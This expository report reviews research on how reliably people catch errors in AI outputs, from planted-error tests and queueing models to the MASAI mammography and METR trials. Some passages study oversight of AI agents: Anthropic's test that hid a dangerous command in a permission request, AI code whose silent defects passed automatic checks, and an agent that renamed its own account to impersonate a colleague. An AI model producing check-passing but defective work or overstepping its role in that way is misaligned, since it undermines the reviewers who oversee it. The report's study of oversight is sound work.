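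Lijo then gave the AI reviewer 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30% but told it that the rate was 3%. It made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief than when it was told the truth, and the share of briefs with a wrong figure after review rose from zero to 22.5%. Under the time values in the instructions, this saved about 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief later. The instructions counted each missed error as 600 minutes, and the reviewer would have broken even only at about 95. It corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the missed errors came from lookups it didn't make. Warning it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

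In Lijo's test, over-trust produced faster and worse review, as predicted, but this is not evidence about people. Lijo tested one AI model, gave it explicit costs, and used planted errors on one kind of task. The drafting AI made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so the test could not show how the reviewer handles natural mistakes. A reviewer that follows the costs in its instructions may also behave quite differently from an employee with a quota.

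### When reviewers run out of time

Reviewers in the model choose their checking time within the capacity limit described earlier. *Flow-by-Flow* considers what happens when volume grows faster than staff. Suppose Team A's volume grows by 30% a year and its review time stays at 50 hours. After a little over four years, the team will have 3,000 outputs to review and 1 minute for each. By the checking model, it will catch 79 errors instead of 60 and miss 221 instead of 40. A manager who counts only caught errors will see a modest increase. At this growth rate, doubling the staff would postpone any given shortage by only 2.6 years.

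A team with enough hours overall can still have long queues, because outputs arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + s²) ÷ 2] × average time per task

Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, and s is the standard deviation of the time per task divided by its average. As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. A few very long tasks also lengthen the wait by raising s.

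In their example, a task takes an hour by hand with little variation. With AI, review takes half an hour, but there is a 15% chance that the reviewer misses an error and it comes back as rework. The average falls to 51 minutes, but the times vary much more. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time when working by hand.

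Each minute of checking also delays every task waiting behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo count this delay as a further drawback of checking and get a rule much like Lijo's, in which reviewers let a draft through unread if its chance of being wrong is below a cut-off. The cut-off rises with congestion. In one calculation, a riskier mix of drafts made the queue longer and raised the cut-off from 11% to 33%. Reviewers would then stop checking a draft with a 25% chance of being wrong, even though the drafts had become riskier overall.

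The AI can relieve an overloaded team only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand. A team can easily misjudge this if customers or another department deal with the missed errors, because its own records leave out that rework. The model is idealised, with a single pool of reviewers who weigh trade-offs rationally. Nobody has yet fitted it to a real workplace.

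### What happened when patent examiners had less time

The best evidence here that people respond to time limits in this way comes from the US patent office. An examiner who cannot give a reason to reject an application must grant it, so approval is the default, as it is for many AI outputs. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied 1.4 million applications. They used the fact that the office gives examiners fewer hours per application after each promotion. In artificial intelligence, for instance, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied to 23.4 at the highest.

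The study followed the same examiners through their careers and found that their grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points as their time for review fell by roughly half. The overall grant rate was 68%. Examiners with less time also supplied a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. Rejections for obviousness, which take the most work, made up a smaller share of all their rejections. Owners were less likely to renew patents granted by examiners at the higher grades, a sign that the additional patents were of lower quality.

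Promotion can also weaken supervision, because examiners at the top grades can sign off their own decisions, and this could explain part of the rise in grant rates. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, when examiners did not gain that authority. Within a grade, they eventually fell as examiners gained experience, then jumped again at the next promotion. That pattern fits a shortage of time better than a gradual loss of care. The study had no direct way to check whether each grant was right, so it supports the direction of the effect but does not provide a catch rate.

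### Why rare errors are easier to miss

A low catch rate can also have a cause other than time. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, separates two things. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the threshold is how much evidence the reviewer wants before overriding. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false correction rate)

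where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Team A's 60% and 2% give a d′ of 2.3.

Suppose its catch rate drops to 26%. If the false correction rate stays at 2%, d′ falls to 1.4, which means the reviewers have become worse at spotting errors, perhaps because they have less time. If they can spot errors as well as before but want stronger evidence before correcting an output, d′ stays at 2.3 and the false correction rate drops to about 0.16%, or one or two per 900 correct outputs. More time would help in the first case, but probably not in the second.

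The threshold for reporting an error tends to rise when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed bags. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not clearly change. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

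A better AI makes errors rarer, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them even if they spend the same time on each output. The number of missed errors can still fall. If errors drop from 100 to 20 per 1,000 outputs and the catch rate drops from 60% to 40%, the team misses 12 errors instead of 40. But a catch rate will be too high an estimate for daily work if it was measured when errors were common, or in a test with so many planted errors that the queue no longer resembled daily work.

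The effect may not be as large in document review. Searching an image for a weapon is different from checking a contract. Smaller studies also found larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. The effect was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and few reviewers of AI outputs get such feedback.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and this also increased false alarms. Rewards can help too, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a target's frequency influenced people more than its reward when the two conflicted.

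### What targets do to the measures

The theory so far concerns reviewers who are trying to do a good job in the time they have. Targets give them another reason to change their behaviour. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People now usually put Goodhart's law more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

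In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the same effort, a bonus for the easily measured one draws effort away from the rest. The employer may then do better to pay a fixed wage than a bonus for the measurable task alone. The argument depends on the tasks competing for effort. If a new tool makes errors easier to find, reviewers can become faster without becoming less careful.

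Review speed is easier to measure than missed errors. A reviewer paid per output can triple their hourly pay by spending 1 minute on each instead of 3. In the running example, this faster review raises the final error rate from 5.8% to 9.2% and makes the override rate look better. It also harms the next version if the developer trains it on approved outputs, because the share of those outputs that are wrong rises from 4.3% to 7.7%.

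A quality target can do harm in the other direction. Suppose the manager pays a bonus for every caught error, and Team A's reviewers respond by overriding on weaker suspicion. If their sensitivity stays the same, raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% also raises false corrections from 18 to about 64. The team now makes 144 overrides per 1,000 outputs instead of 78. At 10 minutes per write-up, the extra overrides add 11 hours of work. If every false correction makes a correct output wrong, the final error rate rises from 5.8% to 8.4%, even though the reviewers miss only half as many errors. If false corrections are harmless, the final error rate falls from 4% to 2%, and the manager has to decide whether that is worth the extra hours.

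## Experiments with planted errors: how much reviewers catch

Team A's 60% catch rate was invented, but a manager can measure a real one by planting errors. Airport security has tested baggage screeners this way for decades. Software inserts fake images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-rays of real bags, a technique called threat image projection. After the screener flags or misses the fake image, the machine reveals that it was a test and logs the result.

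### How the test works

The tester starts with an output that contains one known error, such as a patient letter with the wrong dose. Software mixes it in with ordinary outputs in the same format and records what the reviewer does. If the reviewer approves the flawed output, the software must hold it back so that no patient or customer receives it.

The tester also needs the reviewers' decisions on outputs known to be right, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. In *EduPanel*, for example, experts revised their ratings almost as often when the AI output was right as when it was a planted error, so the errors probably didn't cause most of the revisions.

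### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the request had changed.

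Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. About 17% refused it when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The late-session rate is only slightly higher than the rate in ordinary use, where Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all permission requests.

Habit is a plausible explanation for the drop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software developers handle such requests, cites older research on browser warnings that found people paid less attention to warnings they had seen many times. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people rather than following the same people through a session. The testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

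Because the study used a single command, it also measures a catch rate only for the group, not for individuals. Everyone might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven might catch nearly all of them. A manager would respond to the first case with a better review process and to the second with better selection or training.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and none of their own code was at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why an automated check would replace most permission requests by default.

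### Catching errors in drafts and code

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccines, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians noticed that error.

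At least 13 physicians missed each error, but only seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four edited each draft and left the error in. A review log would record their edits as overrides. The earlier formula for the override rate would count them as caught errors, because it treats every override of a wrong output as a fix. A test with planted errors has to check whether the reviewer removed the error.

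Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect: it passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. Participants had read that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

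The rate varied even more between defects, from 8% for the hardest to 75% for the easiest. A catch rate therefore depends on which errors the tester chose as well as on the reviewers. Biro and colleagues used only four errors, and a different four could have given quite a different figure. Two teams can compare their catch rates only if they planted the same errors or errors of similar difficulty.

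Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how participants missed the other 43 defects:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the automatic ones | 6 |
| Only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check of a real requirement, but not the broken one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

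In one task, the agent wrote a billing function that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not have revealed this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the error, because the balance should have been zero. Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking, so a log that only records whether a reviewer ran a test would have made them look diligent.

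### Time and confidence

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. The direction of this difference fits the checking model described earlier, but the longer time includes repairing the code. Some participants may also have kept looking because they had already noticed something odd. So we can't tell from these figures how many more defects people would catch if they were given five extra minutes.

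Reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the error. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had caught the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the patient-message study, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

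Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. The average rating was 4.14 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's reviews with each other, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. People would probably also rate themselves less honestly if a manager used the ratings to judge staff.

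A better review tool can also raise reviewers' confidence without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. Users found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### Faulty advice in a randomised trial

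Anthropic's study and the patient-message simulation had no comparison group, so they show how many errors people missed but not how well those people would have done with good AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with such a group, run in Pakistan in summer 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

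Blinded graders gave the physicians' reasoning an average score of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with faulty advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not affect performance on those cases, the physicians with faulty advice got about 62% of the other three right, compared with about 90% in the other group. The 62% doesn't measure how often physicians caught errors, because some never saw the faulty advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

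Radiologists did much worse in another experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

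### Agreement and influence

When a reviewer and an AI system give the same answer, the reviewer may have followed the AI or may have thought so all along. Measures of appropriate reliance separate the two by recording the reviewer's judgment before and after seeing the output. If the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final judgment − first judgment| ÷ |AI's answer − first judgment|

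For the pathologist who moved from 30% to 50% after seeing the system's 60%, the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 30, or two thirds.

For right-or-wrong answers, the informative cases are those in which either the reviewer or the AI was right at first, but not both. Suppose a team judges 100 cases twice, and 35 of them are of this kind:

| First judgment | AI output | Final judgment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
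| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 |

Two measures by Schemmer and colleagues summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of useful corrections the reviewers accepted, here 15 ÷ 20 = 75%. Relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice they resisted when they had been right at first, here 6 ÷ 15 = 40%. If they changed no other answers, the team gets six more cases right with the AI than without it. Comparing accuracy alone would show that gain but not the nine correct judgments the reviewers gave up.

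*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger set of measures on this idea and applies it to four medical studies with simulated AI support. Its influence index is the reviewer's agreement with the AI after seeing its answer minus their agreement before, both corrected for chance. Two of the studies show why the index is more informative than agreement alone. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in MRI scans, and in the other, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays.

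| | Knee MRI | Spine X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 71% | 72% |
| Answers that people changed after seeing the AI's | 6% | 24% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Self-anchoring ratio | 6.94 | 0.20 |

Agreement was almost the same for radiologists and orthopaedists, but the AI hardly influenced the radiologists and influenced the orthopaedists a good deal. The self-anchoring ratio compares the odds that people kept a wrong judgment despite correct advice with the odds that they accepted the correction. The radiologists mostly kept their wrong judgments. The X-ray study used only 12 images, so its exact figures are uncertain.

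Campagner and colleagues also combine several patterns into a score called appropriate influence, which is above zero when people use the advice better than chance would predict. The score is hard to interpret. The orthopaedists' odds of an error halved once they saw the AI's answer, the largest improvement in the four studies, yet their score was −0.22. One reason is that cases where the person and the AI are both right add to the score only if the person becomes more confident, which is impossible if they were already certain.

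### Judging before seeing the output

Asking reviewers to commit to a judgment first may also protect them from bad advice, because they can then compare the AI's answer with their own. In all four of Campagner and colleagues' studies, which used this order, people who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice far more often than they gave in. But in two of the four, people who were wrong at first rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it. Committing first may therefore reduce missed errors but increase false corrections.

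None of the four studies had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so they can't show how much of this was due to committing to an answer first. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions much more often, but they were different people doing a different task.

The extra time is easiest to see in the largest of the four studies, in which 274 specialists and trainees assessed endoscopy videos of 15 to 20 seconds. They answered after watching each video, then watched it again with the AI's arrows and circles. The second viewing adds 25 to 33 minutes per 100 videos. Participants changed 8% of their answers, for a net gain of about three correct answers per 100, or roughly 8 to 11 minutes of extra viewing per error removed. This figure reflects what the AI support added to a person's own judgment, not the benefit of committing to an answer before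 seeing the AI's marks.

By these counts, AI support prevents about one error in every 33 decisions. Campagner and colleagues estimate one in every 12, using a formula based on the standardised effect size. A manager who used their figure would expect AI support to prevent almost three times as many errors.

For longer work, such as the earlier example of a job that takes 30 minutes by hand, reviewers who had to write their own version first would save no time by using the AI draft. A team could require this for a random 5% of outputs, adding 25 hours per 1,000 outputs to Team A's 50 hours of review. It could also ask reviewers to commit to a much smaller judgment. Before opening the draft, a physician could note whether the patient's message needs urgent care, which takes seconds and might have helped in the blood clot and ketoacidosis cases.

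Another remedy is to warn reviewers about doubtful outputs without changing the order. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians received faulty advice on three of six cases. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light would also be of little use against mistakes that all the models share.

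### Planted errors and real ones

A catch rate on planted errors applies to daily work only if the planted errors are about as common and as hard to spot as real ones. In most of these experiments, they were probably too common. Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22% of their drafts, and the two ChatGPT trials included faulty advice in three of six cases. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe a study of simulated cancer patients' messages in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Since rare errors are easier to miss, catch rates may be lower in practice than in the experiments. Anthropic's study, with only one dangerous command per session, had the lowest catch rate, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to rarity alone.

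Low stakes in an experiment may instead lead reviewers to check less. One participant in the coding study said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of real heart recordings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians rejected the wrong label in about three quarters of cases, a much higher share than in the experiments with patient messages or code.

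Some real errors develop over many steps, which makes them difficult to plant. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of AI agents. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In another run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A test that plants one obviously dangerous command can't measure whether a reviewer would notice errors like these.

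Reviewers may also learn to expect the test. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had performed. The catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants ran extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were better at exposing the defects. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may account for part of the improvement. The feedback succeeded as training, but the 51% rate describes people who suspect a trap, unlike most reviewers in their ordinary work.

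The extra alertness may not last. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A team that plants errors regularly can look for this kind of learning by comparing how often reviewers catch their first planted error with how often they catch later ones of similar difficulty. If reviewers catch a growing share of planted errors but blind audits find as many missed errors as before, the reviewers have probably learned to recognise planted errors without getting better at reviewing.

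## Trials of whole workflows: what human review costs and adds

Planted errors show how many mistakes reviewers catch. To find out whether the review is worth the time it takes, a manager has to compare the final results of three complete workflows: a person working alone, the AI alone, and the AI with human review.

### The net value of review

Compared with using the AI's outputs unchecked, review is worth

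net value = errors prevented × cost per error − reviewer time − errors introduced × cost per error

with everything in the same unit, such as hours. Per 1,000 outputs, Team A prevents 60 errors, introduces 18 and spends 50 hours. If each error takes two hours to deal with later, the review is worth 120 − 50 − 36 = 34 hours. If each error takes one hour, the review loses 8 hours.

Work done by hand has to be measured separately for comparison. Suppose someone times and audits 1,000 of the same jobs done without AI, and finds that each takes 30 minutes and that 40 are wrong.

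| Per 1,000 jobs | Working hours | Wrong results | Total hours at 1 hour per error | At 2 hours per error | At 40 hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 500 | 40 | 540 | 580 | 2,100 |
| AI alone | 0 | 100 | **100** | 200 | 4,000 |
| AI with review | 50 | 58 | 108 | **166** | 2,370 |

If each error is counted as 40 hours, the person working alone has the lowest total. AI with review is the best choice only if an error is counted as between 71 minutes and 25 hours. These totals leave out repair time and the price of the AI, and every error has the same weight in them, although errors are rarely equally serious.

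If the AI makes no errors, review can only add time and expense. Lijo had a cheaper AI model draft 20 financial briefs and a stronger model check them, then compared this with the stronger model working alone. No errors got through either way, but drafting plus review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

Few studies measure all three workflows: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. A trial that compares people with and without AI can show whether to adopt the AI, but it can't show whether people with AI do better than the AI alone.

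### People and AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. The AI systems in these experiments are now several generations old, so the average is a poor guide to what review adds today.

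A more recent experiment had a better result, even though the AI was more accurate than the people. It concerned default judgments, which a US court can grant to a creditor when the debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

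They then built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommends an answer and links to the supporting quote or table in the case file. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Three trained annotators set the correct answers by majority vote.

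| Average over seven requirements | Accuracy | Time per requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% | 49 seconds |
| AI alone | 93% | – |
| Students with AI | 94% | 37 seconds |

Students using the assistant took 26% less time to review than students working alone, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. On the five requirements where the reduction in time was statistically significant, it ranged from 24% to 34%.

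The students added only about one percentage point over the AI alone, which could be chance. If the difference is real, it comes to about 7 fewer wrong answers per 100 cases, for about 7 hours of review. An hour of review per error is probably worthwhile if the error would have made somebody lose wages to a debt they did not owe, but not if it would have led only to a small correction in the paperwork.

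Average accuracy can also hide changes in the most serious errors. One requirement is that the creditor must not ask for more than in the original complaint. Students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 excessive requests, while students without it caught 11, a large improvement for the debtors. But accuracy on this requirement rose only from 90% to 91%, because students with the assistant also rejected slightly more valid requests.

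### Why speed and accuracy improved together

The case files averaged about 55 pages, and the answer was often a single date or amount. Finding it takes much longer than checking a highlighted quote. The checking model described earlier predicts that making errors easier to find will shorten review and reduce missed errors, and the differences between requirements fit this prediction. For the date of the last payment, which could be anywhere in several documents, time fell by 34% and errors by 47%. Time fell by 7% when students only had to look in one known place and by 18% when they had to reason through a chain of owners of the debt, but neither of these savings was statistically significant.

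It also helped that the AI was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. The students still caught most of its mistakes but sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on cases that unaided students got right.

Consultants in an earlier experiment had neither advantage. Lijo reanalyses a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that gave consultants GPT-4 for a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants given the model and an overview of how to prompt it finished in 26 minutes, compared with 38 for those without the model, but only 60% reached the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Using the model therefore saves time overall only if correcting a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes.

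The gains in the court study may not carry over fully to a real court. Court attorneys have more experience than the students, less time per case and no standard checklist. The students also used the assistant for only a few hours, too short a time to develop habits of over-reliance. The answer key isn't perfect either. Errors fell most (by 62%) on the requirement about the balance of the debt, where the annotators agreed least before the majority vote (Cohen's kappa of 0.50). Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court itself.

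### Counting the cancers that screening missed

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI in a working health service and followed patients long enough to count the cancers that screening missed. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

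In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to look at the images before switching on the AI's marks around suspicious areas.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
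|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The first four rows come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Nobody timed the readings, but Lång, Josefsson and colleagues assumed a pace of 50 readings per hour in the trial's early safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. At that pace, the full trial saved about 970 hours of radiologists' time, before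 counting the cost of the AI.

These results did not yet show that quality had been maintained with less reading. When a radiologist clears a mammogram, the woman goes home without a biopsy, so nobody learns at that point whether she had cancer. Counting the cancers found at screening therefore leaves out the missed ones, just as auditing only a team's overrides leaves out the errors it accepted. Radiologists in the AI group could have found more cancers among the high-scoring women and still missed more among the 92% whose images had only one reader. Some of the extra cancers might also never have caused harm, and finding those doesn't help the patient.

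The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so counting them captures many of the errors that matter most. This required at least two years of follow-up.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double-reading group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had designed the MASAI trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin. The trial is therefore good evidence that using one reader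 instead of two for most mammograms did not make interval cancers much more common.

The MASAI trial is weaker evidence that missed cancers became less common. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", and the count was lower with AI support, at 82 against 93, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that the 12% fall was not statistically significant. It also cites two non-randomized studies in which AI support raised cancer detection by 17% and 18%, so MASAI is not the only study to find a higher detection rate.

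The last row of the table is the catch rate for the whole screening process, 338 ÷ (338 + 82) in the AI group. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. Randomly assigned groups of this size should have roughly the same number of cancers, yet by the end of the follow-up doctors had found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the remaining 65 may be due to chance. The rest are cancers that would have appeared after the follow-up ended or never caused symptoms.

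The types of cancer found don't show which explanation is right. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. But Hernström and colleagues report that invasive cancers of the lowest grade rose from 67 to 100, the largest increase of any grade. If AI support mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, later screening rounds should find fewer advanced ones.

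MASAI compared two ways of using radiologists and had no group in which the AI decided alone. The safety analysis of the first 80,000 women gives some idea of what the radiologists contributed. The AI marked 490 examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Calling back all 490 automatically would have added 301 women to the 861 whom the radiologists called back in the whole AI group, and most of those 301 probably did not have cancer.

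In the same analysis, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations for every cancer they found among women with scores of 1 to 7, and 212 for every cancer among those with scores of 8 or 9. At 50 readings an hour, that is about 100 hours per cancer in the lower group and 4 in the higher. A health service that wanted to cut reading further would start with the lowest scores, but it would need another trial with a long follow-up to learn which cancers that would miss.

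### Measured time and remembered time

MASAI counted readings, but many organisations ask their staff how much time AI saves. A 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests that the answers can be badly wrong. It involved 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

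Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, although they thought it had made them faster. Lijo puts the gap between their estimates and the measured effect at about 40 percentage points. The measured time includes checking and repairing the AI's code, so the 19% is the difference between a person working alone and a person using AI.

Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that total hours on the same tasks rose by 24%. The 19% slowdown is an average of proportional changes, in which every task counts equally. One measure can show a slowdown when the other shows a speedup. If AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 200-minute task to 160, the average proportional change is a slowdown of about 10%, but total working time falls by 17%. The net value formula uses total hours, so 24% is the more useful figure for a manager.

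Both figures are imprecise because there were only 16 developers. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, and the method that Lijo prefers for small groups gives an interval that just includes no effect. The trial also can't show how often AI helped, because each task was done only once and nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. Developers also spent about 5 minutes more per task fixing AI-assisted code after a colleague reviewed it than they did on code written without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

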